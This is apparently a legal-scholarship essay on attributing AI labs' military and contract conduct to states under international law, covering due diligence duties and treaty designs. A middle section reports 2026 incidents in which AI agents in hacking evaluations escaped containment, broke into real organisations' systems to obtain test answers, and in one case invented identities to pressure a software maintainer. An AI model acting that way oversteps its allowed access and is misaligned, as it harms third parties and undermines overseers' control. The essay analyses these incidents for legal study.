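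Sometimes the injured state could avoid the question of whether the lab's conduct counts as the contracting state's. Boutin points out in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that a state's purchase of AI technology is itself the state's conduct. If a treaty barred governments from acquiring a certain kind of model, buying one would breach the treaty, no matter who had built the model.

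### Design choices made before any operation

Much of what a model does in a war depends on decisions its developers made months earlier, such as which data to train it on and which answers to reward. Boutin cites an experiment in which a program trained to tell wolves from huskies relied on the snow in the background. Similarly, if most of the missile launchers in a targeting model's training photographs were parked among trees, the model might mistake a farmer's truck in a wood for a launcher.

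The effective control test in Article 8 seems badly suited to such a mistake. It applies to a specific operation, but there was no operation, and perhaps no war, when the developers chose the photographs. The lab may also have made the same choice for all its customers, not just the army. *Code of War* (Bechrakis, 2026) describes a related problem in criminal law, which usually focuses on the guilt of leaders, commanders and the people who carry out an attack, but private design choices now shape the options those people see.

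Which act counts as the operation depends on the injured state's complaint. If it complains that an army bombed the farmer's truck, the operation is the air strike, which is the state's own act whatever was wrong with the photographs. If it complains that a lab trained a forbidden model, the operation is the training run. On Tonkin's approach, a three-month run in one data center would count as a single operation at least as easily as a contract to guard a compound.

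The objection is much stronger when a lab makes a design choice for all its users. Suppose a treaty requires all advanced models to refuse to help people make biological weapons, and a lab with a Pentagon contract releases a commercial model without that safeguard. The lab isn't using public power, so Article 5 doesn't apply. The Pentagon didn't request the omission or control the work, so Article 8 doesn't apply either.

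A military request may account for only part of a change that a lab makes to every version of its model. Suppose the Pentagon asks a lab to remove a type of refusal from the military version, and the lab finds it cheaper to remove that refusal from all versions. The lab changed the military version on the state's instructions. But it could have met the request without changing the public version, so the change to the public version was the lab's own conduct.

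The contractor precedent thus gives the least guidance on the decisions through which labs have the most influence. According to Mouratidi, governments increasingly recognize that companies play a "decisive role" in military AI through their design and data choices. She fears that companies' practices could over time become accepted as what the law requires. She suggests that lawyers learn from research on social media companies, whose rules govern much of what people can say online. That research may help explain labs' power, but it wouldn't give an injured state a claim against a lab's government.

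### Refusals as a sign of independence

A security company may turn down a job, but it doesn't usually tell an army which operations are off limits. AI labs have come closer to doing so. Bechrakis argues that limits on military force, once set mostly by treaties and customary law, increasingly come from contracts and companies' internal safety rules. A government could argue that a company able to refuse the Pentagon, as Anthropic did over its two remaining usage limits, is plainly not the Pentagon's instrument.

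A lab's refusals of government requests would be a good reply to a claim that it was a de facto organ of the state, because such a body must depend on the state completely. They are less useful against a claim based on instructions. If a lab refuses nine requests and carries out the tenth, it still acts on the state's instructions in the tenth case. The refusals show that the lab had a choice, but Article 8 covers willing contractors as well as reluctant ones.

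A model's refusals matter more if the injured state is trying to prove control. If a model refuses a task and officials can't override the refusal, they lack control over that part of the operation. A written usage limit is weaker evidence that they lack control, because users may be able to ignore it.

Limits can also change. OpenAI's policy once prohibited "military and warfare" uses in general, but Bechrakis recounts that the company replaced this ban in 2024 with narrower rules against particular harms. A tribunal should therefore look at which limits were in force when the lab acted and whether they worked, though Bechrakis warns that outsiders can rarely check the latter.

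The lab's independence hardly matters under Article 5. A private prison may turn away inmates it has no room for, but it still exercises public power over those it accepts. Similarly, a lab with legal authority to break into foreign networks might refuse to enter hospital networks, but it would still be using public power when it entered a ministry's network.

Articles 5 and 8 treat independence differently because they rest on different links to the state. Article 8 is based on the state's part in the particular act, so it matters who decided on it. Article 5 is based on the public power itself, and people who hold such power usually have some freedom in how they use it.

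A model's refusal can cause harm. Suppose a model that helps plan air strikes won't process a map because a hospital is marked on it, and officers attack without checking the area some other way. Unless officials had asked for this behavior, training the model to refuse was the lab's own conduct. But the duty to avoid the hospital belongs to the armed forces, and they can't pass it on to their supplier.

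### AI agents that went beyond their tests

A guard who fires into traffic has decided to shoot, but an AI agent may do harm that nobody at the lab or in the government chose. Several such cases came to light in the summer of 2026.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability, with some safeguards reduced, in what it calls a highly isolated environment. The models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

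The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that helped run the tests. Most of the time, the models mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. One older model recognized that its target was real and continued, while the newest model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own.

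OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their own products, so these intrusions were private conduct. In a third case, a government ran the test. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with agents built on seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

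AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off filters that the developers normally use to block dangerous hacking. In a post on 4 August, OpenAI (2026) added that the instructions listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of bounds. The instructions didn't explain how the agents could use the open internet.

### Whose act it is when nobody chose it

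Boutin, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, starts from the rule that a state can act only through people. If a machine causes harm, the injured state has to find a human act or omission that contributed to the harm and is attributable to the state. The person at the screen may not be the right place to look. An officer with seconds to approve a recommendation, based on more data than anyone could read, may be in charge only on paper. Boutin therefore also considers the people who developed the system or decided to use it, and distinguishes four situations:

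- A soldier uses image-recognition software as an aid while also watching the scene directly. The soldier's own conduct is enough for attribution.
- An air defense system fires by itself after someone activates it. The operator has too little time to make real use of an override, so attribution rests on the decision to deploy the system and set its limits.
- A system recommends targets, and an officer accepts or rejects them. Attribution rests on the officer or on the officials who adopted the system, depending on how much real judgment the officer could exercise.
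- A future system acts so independently that its behavior has only a faint link to any human decision. A court could perhaps treat the system itself as the state's agent under Article 8, but Boutin is wary of this because it suggests that machines can be legal persons.

She concludes that military AI creates no gap in state responsibility.

In Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024), Rohit Gupta calls Boutin's reliance on causation a fundamental error, because the International Law Commission did not make factual causation a basis for state responsibility. An officer's order is an act of the state because of the officer's position, regardless of how much the order contributed to the harm. Gupta also says that Boutin absolves the state when systems are fully autonomous.

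The second criticism is unfair, since Boutin describes a way to hold the state responsible even then, though she dislikes it. The first is partly right, because causation can't show whether a person acts for the state. But the injured state still has to identify the act it is complaining about and connect it to the breach, and Boutin's four situations help it do so.

Other scholars would attribute the machine's behavior to the state directly. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) suggests that if armies ever field fully autonomous weapons, it might be fairer to treat them as state agents, much like organs of the state. Gupta replies that the Articles were written with human conduct in mind, so this would be new law. He also reports a simpler argument by Paola Gaeta, that the state is responsible even for a fully autonomous system because a state actor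 deployed it. Her argument is the most convincing of these. If a navy missile veers off course and sinks a fishing boat, the state is responsible because its navy fired the missile, and there is no need to decide whether the missile was a state official.

Under Boutin's approach, if developers influence the outcome more than operators do, and the developers work for a private frontier lab, some of the most important human conduct isn't the state's unless Article 5 or Article 8 applies to it. The injured state would do better to focus on the official who adopted the model, because that official's decision is an act of the state even if the lab made every design choice. Boutin says that adopting or deploying a system without verifying its reliability can directly contribute to violations on the battlefield.

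### The same behavior under a government contract

The British case is the easiest because AISI is a government body. Anthropic and OpenAI supplied the models, but AISI's officials decided to start the agents, connect them to the internet and switch off the filters. Those decisions were acts of the United Kingdom under Article 4. The officials also stopped the agents within an hour of the first alert, so the agents were not beyond human control. If the malicious code had got through and damaged computers abroad, Britain could not have avoided attribution by saying that the agents had gone beyond the task. The injured state would still have had to show that Britain had breached an obligation.

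Lack of intent would not usually help the government. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) notes that states accused of using force unlawfully have often pleaded a mistake, but that courts have long emphasized objective facts over motives. Some obligations depend on intent or reasonable care, but that affects whether the state breached the obligation, not whether the conduct counts as the state's.

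The government might also plead force majeure. Article 23 excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to comply with an obligation. A state can't use this excuse if it helped cause the situation or accepted the risk of it. A government that removed a model's safeguards and connected it to the internet would struggle to call the result unforeseen, particularly since the 2026 disclosures.

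Suppose an agency pays a lab to test a model's hacking ability, and the lab runs the test itself. The contract requires a sealed environment, but the agents escape and break into a foreign company, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. A tribunal would probably treat the intrusion as the lab's own conduct, because the agency had ordered a measurement and required the lab to keep the agents contained. The injured state could argue that the escape was incidental to the task, since the lab was following instructions when it ran the test and the agents broke out only to complete it.

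The agency would be in a weaker position if the lab had warned it of the danger and it had still insisted on open internet access and no filters. The lab would then have created those conditions on the state's instructions, and the intrusion would look much more like an incidental result of what the agency had ordered. Attribution under Article 8 would be unlikely if the cause was a misunderstanding between the lab and an outside testing company, as in Anthropic's case, and the agency knew nothing about it.

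Live operations make attribution considerably more likely. According to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, a presidential memorandum of August 2026 ordered the creation of a program in which authorized private companies will conduct surveillance and other cyber operations against foreign criminal groups, under federal control and oversight. The memorandum forbids operations likely to kill or seriously injure people, but not the use of AI agents.

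A lab that joined this program would probably be exercising delegated authority, because the government would have authorized it to do things that are normally crimes. If its AI agents broke into the network of a company unconnected to the criminals, Article 7 would prevent the United States from avoiding responsibility by citing the limits it had set. Gupta reads Article 7 as covering people who exceed their authority, not an AI system itself. But the lab's staff would have launched the agents as part of the authorized work, so the injured state could cite the staff's conduct.

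Just Security recommends that any AI used in the program have real-time monitoring and a way for operators to shut it down. If government officials held those controls during an operation, that would also help an injured state prove effective control.

The same article mentions press reports from June that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency use the company's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations. If those reports are accurate, attribution to the state would be in doubt only where Anthropic's engineers, rather than the agency's own staff, ran the model.

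AI agents may be easier to investigate than armed guards. The guards at Nisour Square left no complete record of what they had been told and what they thought they saw. An agent's logs may record its task, its limits and each step it took. Anthropic used such logs to reconstruct events that had begun in April. But the lab and the agency would hold the logs and might refuse to release them. That refusal could count against the government, as Russia's failure to provide evidence counted against it in the Litvinenko case.

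## What a state owes when the lab's conduct is not its own

When a lab's conduct isn't attributable to any state, a government may still have broken the law by failing to prevent the harm, supervise the lab or punish the people responsible. The jurists who considered the 1923 murders on the Greek-Albanian border made the same distinction.

This second route to responsibility matters most when a government does not involve itself in how the lab works. An agency that orders a capability without asking about the method may avoid giving the instructions that Article 8 requires. But if the law obliged the agency to ask, the state has breached its own obligation by not asking.

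### The duties in the Montreux Document

Under Statement 3, a contracting state must do what is within its power to ensure that the companies it hires respect the laws of war. It must see that their staff know the rules and have suitable training. It must not encourage violations, and must take appropriate measures to prevent them. If violations happen, it must act against them through regulations, discipline or the courts. Under Statement 4, the state must also pass any laws it needs to meet its human rights obligations and, "in specific circumstances", prevent, investigate and remedy contractors' misconduct.

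Statements 14 and 15 give the company's home state nearly the same duties as the contracting state. The main difference in the ICRC text is that a home state only has to spread knowledge of the Geneva Conventions among its companies, while a contracting state has to ensure that the companies' staff are trained. Statements 9 and 10 give the territorial state, where the company operates, the same duties as the home state.

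The duties about the laws of war come from Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, in which states promise to respect the conventions and "ensure respect" for them. Nobody doubts that this binds a state at war that hires contractors, but it is less certain that it binds a home state at peace. According to Tonkin, the legal scholar Frits Kalshoven concluded from the drafting records that the drafters did not mean to make states enforce the conventions in wars they were not fighting. She thinks later practice has superseded that reading. UN bodies have repeatedly called on all states to ensure respect, and in 2004 the International Court of Justice held that Article 1 binds every party, "whether or not it is a party to a specific conflict".

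### The standard of due diligence

The leading judgment on what such a duty demands is the ICJ's ruling on the Bosnian genocide. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed thousands of Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. The government in Belgrade had supported those forces for years, but the court could not attribute the killings to Serbia. *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007), the court's press release, announced that Serbia had nevertheless broken its duty to prevent genocide.

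A state must try to prevent the harm, using all means reasonably available to it, and is responsible if it manifestly fails to take measures within its power that might have helped. How much it must do depends largely on its influence over the people who may do the harm, which depends on its distance from them and its political, military and financial ties to them. Belgrade, for example, had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other government did.

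The state must also have known of the serious danger, or been in a position where it should have known, but it need not have been certain. On 14 July 1995 the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, told the Serbian president, Slobodan Milošević, that he was seriously concerned about Srebrenica. An American general later testified that Milošević had admitted warning the Bosnian Serb commander and saying that the commander "didn't listen to me". Milošević denied saying this. The court found no sign that Belgrade had tried to stop the killings, and thought its claim that it was powerless was hard to reconcile with its known influence.

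Serbia could not avoid responsibility by arguing that any effort it made would have failed, because several states acting together might have succeeded.

A government that hires a lab usually has plenty of influence over it. Tonkin regards the contract of hire as a clear means of influencing a company, even one working overseas. She adds that a state must take more care when the risk is greater, and that the care required also depends on its resources. The state must have suitable laws and institutions in place beforehand, and must then use them.

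During the American Civil War, private British yards built warships for the Confederacy, and the United States claimed compensation from Britain. Britain proposed that due diligence mean only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The arbitrators rejected this, and Britain couldn't excuse itself by pointing to gaps in its own neutrality law. Similarly, a government with a duty to restrain its labs couldn't excuse itself by saying that its parliament had never passed an AI law.

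### How far these duties can replace attribution

Two writers on military contractors think these duties cover much of the conduct that can't be attributed to the state. Hoppe (2008), in *Passing the Buck*, describes a gap between a state's responsibility for its soldiers and its responsibility for contractors doing similar jobs, and finds that duties to prevent and punish narrow it. Tonkin calls the duty to ensure respect an "alternative pathway" to responsibility, which is most useful when the injured state can't prove effective control.

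At Abu Ghraib, for example, the Army supervised CACI's interrogators poorly. This weakens any claim that the United States controlled them but strengthens a claim that it neglected its own duties. According to Tonkin, about 35 percent of the contract interrogators had no formal military training in interrogation, and neither CACI nor the government had run adequate background checks. An injured state could rely on those facts even if it found no order to abuse anyone.

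But Hoppe points out that these are only duties of diligence, and that they weaken outside a state's territory. A government that vetted a lab, supervised it properly and acted on warnings may owe nothing, however badly the lab behaved. Forlati notes in *The Legal Obligation to Prevent Genocide* that the court avoided spelling out what prevention requires and held states responsible only for manifest breaches. If other tribunals follow the court, a government whose supervision was mediocre might escape responsibility.

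Human rights duties depend mainly on where the victim is. The UN Human Rights Committee has extended them to people abroad who are in a state's "power or effective control", such as a man whom Uruguayan agents kidnapped in another country. Prisoners whom the United States held in Iraq fit that description. A woman whose phone calls a lab's model analyzes from another continent probably doesn't.

The limit on subject matter is the most serious for an AI agreement. Statements 3 and 14 concern the laws of war, and Statements 4 and 15 concern human rights. A lab violates neither body of law by training a model larger than a treaty allows. The Bosnian judgment doesn't fill the gap, because the court interpreted only the Genocide Convention and declined to decide whether states have any general duty to prevent private wrongdoing.

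The nearest general rule comes from the Corfu Channel case, which arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946. The court held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid the mines. It reasoned that Albania must have known about the mines and that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. The same rule could apply if a lab's AI agents repeatedly broke into a foreign hospital's network from servers in the United States and the American government knew. It would be harder to apply to a forbidden training run, because if the treaty restricts only what governments themselves do, other states may have no right that a private lab's training would violate.

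An injured state would have to prove different things on each route:

| Point | The lab's conduct is the state's | The state failed in its own duty |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | One that the lab's conduct would breach | A duty to prevent, supervise or punish that covers this kind of harm |
| Link to the lab | Membership of the armed forces, public power, instructions or control | Some means of influencing the lab |
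| Knowledge | Needed only if the obligation requires it | The state knew or should have known of a serious risk |
| Fault | Needed only if the obligation requires it | The state neglected reasonable measures that might have helped |
| Compensation | For injury that the lab's conduct caused | For injury that the state's failure caused |

Bosnia received no compensation because it did not meet the requirement in the last row. It showed that Serbia did nothing to prevent the genocide, but not that action by Serbia would have averted it, so the court only declared that Serbia had broken the law. Britain, by contrast, recovered its full claim from Albania. In a case about a lab, the injured state could readily show that officials' failure to act caused the harm if they could have shut down a dangerous test with one telephone call. It probably couldn't show this if the lab had hidden the test from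 them.

### The contracting state, the home state and the data center

When an American lab serves the Pentagon from a data center in Virginia, the United States is the contracting state, the home state and the territorial state. Tonkin observes that a state's influence is particularly strong when it fills two or three of these roles, so the United States could hardly claim that supervising the lab was another government's job.

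Three countries can also hold these roles separately. The contracting state usually knows the most about the task. The home state may know little about a foreign contract, but it can regulate the company, license its exports and prosecute its managers.

The territorial state is harder to identify for an AI lab. A guard operates where he stands, but a lab's engineers may work in one country, its model may run in a second, and its AI agents may enter networks in a third. The Montreux Document doesn't address this. The country where the data center stands is the best candidate, since its officials can inspect the building, demand records and stop the machines. The country whose networks the agents enter is more likely to be the victim, and has little influence over the lab. But officials in the data center's country may not know what a foreign customer is running there, so the injured state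 would have to show that something should have alerted them.

Microsoft's work for Israel shows how a company can supply technology while the military runs the targeting. *The Role of Private Actors in Military AI Governance* (Ganeeva, 2026) describes this work largely from press reports based on leaked documents. In 2021 the Israeli military signed a three-year contract with Microsoft worth $133 million. Between October 2023 and June 2024, Israel's defense ministry reportedly bought 19,000 hours of engineering support for $10 million. The military reportedly used Microsoft's cloud services to transcribe and translate phone calls and messages, which it then compared with its own targeting systems to locate people. It also obtained OpenAI's GPT-4 through Microsoft.

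In May 2025 Microsoft confirmed that it supplied the ministry with cloud and AI services. It said it had found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms of use, though it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing Palestinians' intercepted phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands, and the next month Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services.

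Israel is the contracting state, and what its soldiers do with the software is its own conduct. If Microsoft's engineers contributed to a violation on their own initiative, Israel would still have had to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Israel wasn't among the 17 states that negotiated the Montreux Document, but it is bound by the Geneva Conventions, on which the document's Statement 3 is based.

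Nothing in Ganeeva's account suggests that the United States, the home state, ordered or controlled Microsoft's work, so attribution to it would fail. A claim would have to rest on the duties in Statements 14 and 15. The United States has legal power over Microsoft, and since the leaks in January 2025 it could hardly deny knowing about the work. But the injured state would need to show that American officials knew or should have known of a serious risk that the services would contribute to violations, and that they neglected measures that might have helped. Complicity would be harder still to prove, because the court in the genocide case required positive help, given with full knowledge of the facts.

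The Netherlands is the territorial state for data held there. Israel is itself the territorial state for data in Microsoft's local data centers, which according to Ganeeva also grew quickly after October 2023.

The American government might cite a case about Italian land mines. An Iraqi man stepped on a mine while clearing a minefield and sued Italy for letting a company sell mines to Iraq without proper controls. The European Commission of Human Rights rejected his claim because the supply was too remote from the injury. Tonkin uses the case to mark the limit of due diligence. But a cloud company, unlike a mine maker, keeps control of what it sells and can withdraw its service at any time, as Microsoft did. As long as the service continues, the home state has a company within its reach that can still prevent harm.

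Boutin warns that states may shift responsibility to one another by claiming that they can't regulate multinational technology companies. In her view, a company's international reach doesn't excuse the state where it is based, though that state owes only reasonable diligence.

### Duties before anyone uses the model

Some duties arise before a model is in use. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Boutin argues that this duty extends beyond weapons because software that helps choose targets may be a "means or method of warfare". Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the protocol, although the Pentagon's own policy has long required legal reviews of new weapons.

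Boutin therefore also relies on the Geneva Conventions' duty to ensure respect, which binds both countries. She argues that it requires states to build the law into military AI from the start, through the choice of data, training and testing. If a system can't be made to comply, the state must stop developing it or redesign it so that people make the decisions the software can't. She writes that "wilful blindness is not an excuse" and that a state that buys a model has to seek information from the supplier and test the model itself.

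The American government has argued against Anthropic that AI models are too opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate like hardware. On Boutin's view, that opacity wouldn't excuse the Pentagon from checking a model it uses in war. If the Pentagon couldn't check a model well enough, it should limit what the model does or leave it out of the operation.

The Geneva Conventions don't mention software design, and Boutin derives these requirements from a very general phrase. A government could accept that it must prevent violations and still deny that the law prescribes how. The advantage of her approach is that a state can be in breach before anyone is hurt. The genocide judgment held that a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only if the event happens, but a state that has promised to review a weapon breaks that promise when it fields the weapon without a review.

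The requirement could be demanding for frontier models. Because Anthropic replaces its models instead of patching them, a legal review of one model may reveal little about its successor. Comparing the new model's answers with the old one's, as the Pentagon does, could miss a legal problem that both models share.

Labs know their models best, but Bruun and Goussac, researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argued in May 2026 on the Red Cross's law and policy blog that states shouldn't leave this work to them. They found few references to the laws of war on the websites and recruitment pages of companies such as Anthropic, Palantir and Anduril. They also think careful design isn't enough, since soldiers may use a system in conditions it wasn't built for. And the laws of war bind states first, so a supplier's assurance can't fulfil a state's duty.

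A targeting model labels an object a military vehicle when its score passes a threshold, which a lab may set wherever the model makes the fewest mistakes overall. But mistaking a bus for a tank is much worse than missing a tank, and how many such mistakes are acceptable depends on where the army will use the model and what other checks it has. Bruun and Goussac want governments to turn their legal obligations into guidance companies can use, then verify the results through independent tests, legal reviews and contracts that require disclosure.

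### What a government hiring a lab should do

The Montreux Document lists 23 good practices for contracting states, which describe some of what this supervision can involve. No state is legally obliged to follow any particular one. Tonkin thinks that neglecting a single practice would generally not breach the duty to ensure respect, but that wholesale disregard for them probably would. Diligent efforts to follow them would usually satisfy the duty. The drafters had security companies in mind, so a government hiring a lab has to adapt the practices.

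A state should first decide which work to keep for its own officials. Running AI agents against a live military target is an obvious candidate. It should then look into the lab's owners, subcontractors, finances and past conduct, even if the lab has a security clearance, and shouldn't choose on price alone. Past conduct would include any tests in which the lab's models escaped, and what the lab changed afterward.

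The contract should require the lab to comply with the laws of war and human rights law, let the government end the work if it doesn't, and provide for reparation to people the lab harms. The practices recommend that guards report any use of force immediately. Similarly, a lab would report at once when an agent leaves its assigned targets. The contract could also set a compute limit, list networks the agents may not enter, and require the lab to disclose its test results and the sources of its training data. If the lab works through another company, such as Palantir, the main contract should hold the lab to equivalent terms and make the main contractor liable for the lab's conduct where the law allows.

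While the lab is doing the work, the government needs trained officials with the authority to oversee it and an independent capacity to audit and investigate it. For AI agents, this means people who read the logs and can stop a run. An agency that collects logs but never reads them would struggle to deny that it should have known what they contained. A government that declined to oversee the lab to avoid appearing to have effective control would expose itself to a negligence claim.

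If something goes wrong, the practices call for penalties that fit the conduct, from removing individuals to ending the contract, and for criminal and civil liability where appropriate. A law that shielded labs from lawsuits would take away one of these tools, so the government would have to rely more on the others.

The practices also recommend publishing general information about contracts and an overview of incidents, redacted where necessary for security, and giving parliament a role in oversight.

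## How a treaty could settle the question

Article 55 of the Articles on State Responsibility lets states replace the general rules on attribution by agreement, so governments negotiating an AI treaty can decide when a lab's conduct counts as theirs. The treaty could restate the general rules, list the contract work that always counts as the state's, presume that contract work counts, or make each state responsible for all AI activity within its reach.

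### How a special rule displaces the general one

Under Article 55, the general rules do not apply "where and to the extent that" special rules govern the same matter. The International Law Commission explains that a treaty may define "State" in a way that produces different results from the usual rules of attribution. Its example is the UN Convention against Torture, which covers torture only if an official inflicts, instigates, consents to or acquiesces in it. The Commission thinks this is probably narrower than the general rules. In one respect it is wider, because the Convention covers torture that an official acquiesced in but neither ordered nor controlled.

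A special rule can be as short as a single clause. The Commission notes that a treaty could stop states from pleading force majeure. If an AI treaty had such a clause, a government couldn't escape responsibility by arguing that nobody foresaw what its contractor's AI agents would do.

Negotiators need to make clear what the special rule replaces. Two rules on the same subject can apply side by side unless they conflict or the parties evidently meant one to exclude the other. In 1974, for example, the European Court of Human Rights held that a specific right to compensation for unlawful detention did not replace the European Convention's general provision on compensation. If an AI treaty listed three kinds of contract work that count as the state's, a government might argue that all other work is private. Negotiators could prevent that argument by adding a sentence stating that the general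 rules still apply.

### Restating the general rules

The mildest design leaves the law as it is and adds an agreed explanation of how it applies to labs, much as the Montreux Document did for PMSCs. It might read:

> The general rules of international law determine when an AI developer's conduct is attributable to a Party. A developer acts on a Party's instructions when it carries out a training run that its contract requires, including a run needed to meet the contract's technical specifications. This explanation does not limit the general rules.

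The last sentence avoids a problem with the Montreux Document, whose bracketed explanations are in places narrower than the Articles.

Governments could accept this text easily because it adds no new obligations. It would still spare tribunals from having to decide whether a government has "instructed" an oversized run when its specification implies one without giving the amount of computing.

The gap arises when a contract orders a capability but leaves the method to the lab. Negotiators could narrow it by borrowing the idea of acquiescence from the Convention against Torture. A run would then also count as the state's if officials knew that the lab planned to exceed the cap and let it go ahead. Merely tolerating private conduct doesn't normally make it the state's, so this rule would change the law and would have to be in the treaty itself rather than in a non-binding statement. The injured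 state would have to prove what the officials knew, and most of the evidence would be in the other government's files.

### Listing the work that always counts

A list would spare the injured state from proving instructions, control or public power. It would only have to show that the lab did something on the list under a government contract:

> The following are acts of a Party when an AI developer, its staff or its subcontractors perform them under a contract with that Party: (a) training a model that the contract requires the developer to deliver; (b) entering a foreign computer network without its operator's permission; (c) operating a model that selects targets for attack. The general rules continue to apply to all other activities.

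Under the clause above, a government may hire the lab but is responsible for the work. A list of inherently governmental functions, such as the American one, instead prohibits the government from hiring a company to perform those functions.

Item (a) covers a lab's training run to reach a capability target, because the lab trains the model in order to deliver it. But the item may cover too much. If a lab trains one general model, sells it to thousands of businesses and gives the defense ministry a copy under contract, the ministry could be responsible for training a product it only bought. The negotiators could exclude models whose training began before the contract was signed, but then a lab and a ministry could avoid responsibility by agreeing informally and signing a week after training starts.

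The UN negotiations on PMSCs show how hard it is to agree on a list. *Weapons, Private Military and Security Companies, and International Law* (Mosidze, 2025) analyzes the weapons article in the fifth draft of the proposed UN text. The draft article would require states to keep PMSCs from obtaining or using weapons whose use international law prohibits. It lists examples in square brackets, including weapons of mass destruction and cyber weapons, but according to a footnote, a number of delegations wanted to delete the list. Some may have thought the examples unnecessary, since the article already refers to prohibited weapons. An attribution list would probably be harder to agree on, because each item would make governments responsible for something they might otherwise disown.

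Small differences in wording could also matter a lot. Mosidze found that the draft sometimes covers PMSCs' personnel and sometimes omits them for no apparent reason. If an AI treaty omitted subcontractors in the same way, a lab that supplied its model to the armed forces through Palantir's platform might fall outside the list.

Lists also go out of date. According to Privacy International's *PI's recommendations to amend draft instrument on private military and security companies*, surveillance technology was not a significant part of PMSCs' services in 2017, when the UN group began its current work, but it is now central to them. AI changes even faster, so the parties could put the list in an annex and amend it by vote, although a government that lost the vote would want the right to opt out.

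### Presuming that contract work is the state's

Under the general rules, the injured state has to prove the link between the lab and the government. A treaty could reverse that burden:

> An AI developer's conduct in performing a contract with a Party counts as an act of that Party unless the Party proves that it did not order, direct or control the conduct, that it took reasonable steps to prevent it, and that the developer was not exercising governmental authority.

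This clause targets governments that order a capability without asking how much computing the lab will use. To avoid responsibility for an oversized run, the government would have to produce the contract, its correspondence with the lab and any training plan it approved. It would succeed if these showed that it had set a compute limit, demanded regular reports and received false ones. If it had never asked about computing, it would be held responsible because it had taken no steps to prevent the breach. A well-drafted contract would therefore protect the government, as long as the government also checked that the lab complied.

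A presumption of state responsibility might force a government to choose between revealing a secret military program and accepting responsibility for a breach it didn't commit. International courts have sometimes been lenient about such secrecy. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain cited naval secrecy in refusing to produce the orders it had given its ships, and the International Court of Justice drew no conclusion from the refusal. Under the presumption, a government that withheld its orders in this way would normally lose.

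A small panel of vetted experts could read the contract in private and report only whether the government had rebutted the presumption. Neither the United States nor China is likely to show a classified AI contract even to such a panel.

The injured state would still have to show that a contract existed and that it covered the training run. The treaty could help by requiring each government to register every contract it has with a lab capable of exceeding the cap, listing names and dates but not contents. It should also define "contract" to include grants, prototype agreements and subcontracts, or governments would have a reason to pay for sensitive work in some other form.

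### Making states responsible for all national AI activity

The broadest design follows Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. In negotiations over the principles behind that treaty, the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for states, while the United States wanted to allow private companies. Under the compromise, companies may operate in space, but states bear "international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. The state concerned must also authorize a company's activities and supervise them continuously.

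An equivalent clause for AI could read:

> An AI training run counts as an act of a Party if the developer is incorporated in that Party or uses a data center on its territory, whether or not the developer works for the Party. Each Party shall license such runs and supervise them continuously.

The injured state would have to prove only that the run took place and that the lab or the data center was within the other state's reach. It would not need to know whether there was a contract.

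This wording is deliberately more explicit than Article VI. Space lawyers disagree about whether Article VI treats a company's conduct as the state's own or holds the state responsible mainly for authorizing and supervising it. The Outer Space Treaty also does not define "national activities", so it is unclear how far a state is responsible for its companies' activities abroad.

The main drawback is that even a careful government would be responsible. If a lab hid a training run from competent inspectors, its government would still have broken the treaty. A small country that rented out a data center could be responsible for a foreign lab it had little capacity to supervise.

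Space is also easier to supervise than AI. Rockets are hard to hide and few companies launch them, whereas thousands of companies develop AI software. A rule covering all AI activity would make governments responsible for every startup's chatbot. A rule limited to very large training runs is more realistic, because few companies can afford them and officials can find the data centers they require.

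Governments could pass some of the financial risk on to the labs. Britain's Outer Space Act of 1986 requires license holders to indemnify the government against claims arising from their activities. *Addressing risks to human rights and the rule of law*, Orlando's report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, proposes requiring PMSCs to carry enough insurance to compensate victims. A licensing law could require the same of labs, but insurance would only help pay for the consequences of a breach, and the state would still have broken its treaty commitment.

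### The oversized training run under each design

If a lab with a defense contract exceeded a treaty's training cap of 10²⁷ computing operations, whether the run counted as the state's would depend on the treaty's design. The table shows the result under each design.

| Design | The contract orders the run | The contract sets only a capability target | The lab trains the model for commercial customers |
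|---|---|---|---|
| Restated general rules | Yes | Only if officials knowingly insisted on the run, approved it or controlled it | No |
| List of contract work | Yes | Yes, if the model is for delivery under the contract | No |
| Presumption | Yes | Yes, unless the state proves otherwise | No, if the run was separate from the contract |
| Responsibility for national activity | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A government worried that its rivals will use capability contracts to get around the cap should therefore prefer a list or a presumption to a restatement. Of the two, a presumption seems better suited, because it doesn't require predicting which tasks labs will do in five years, and a government can clear itself by showing that it supervised its contractor properly.

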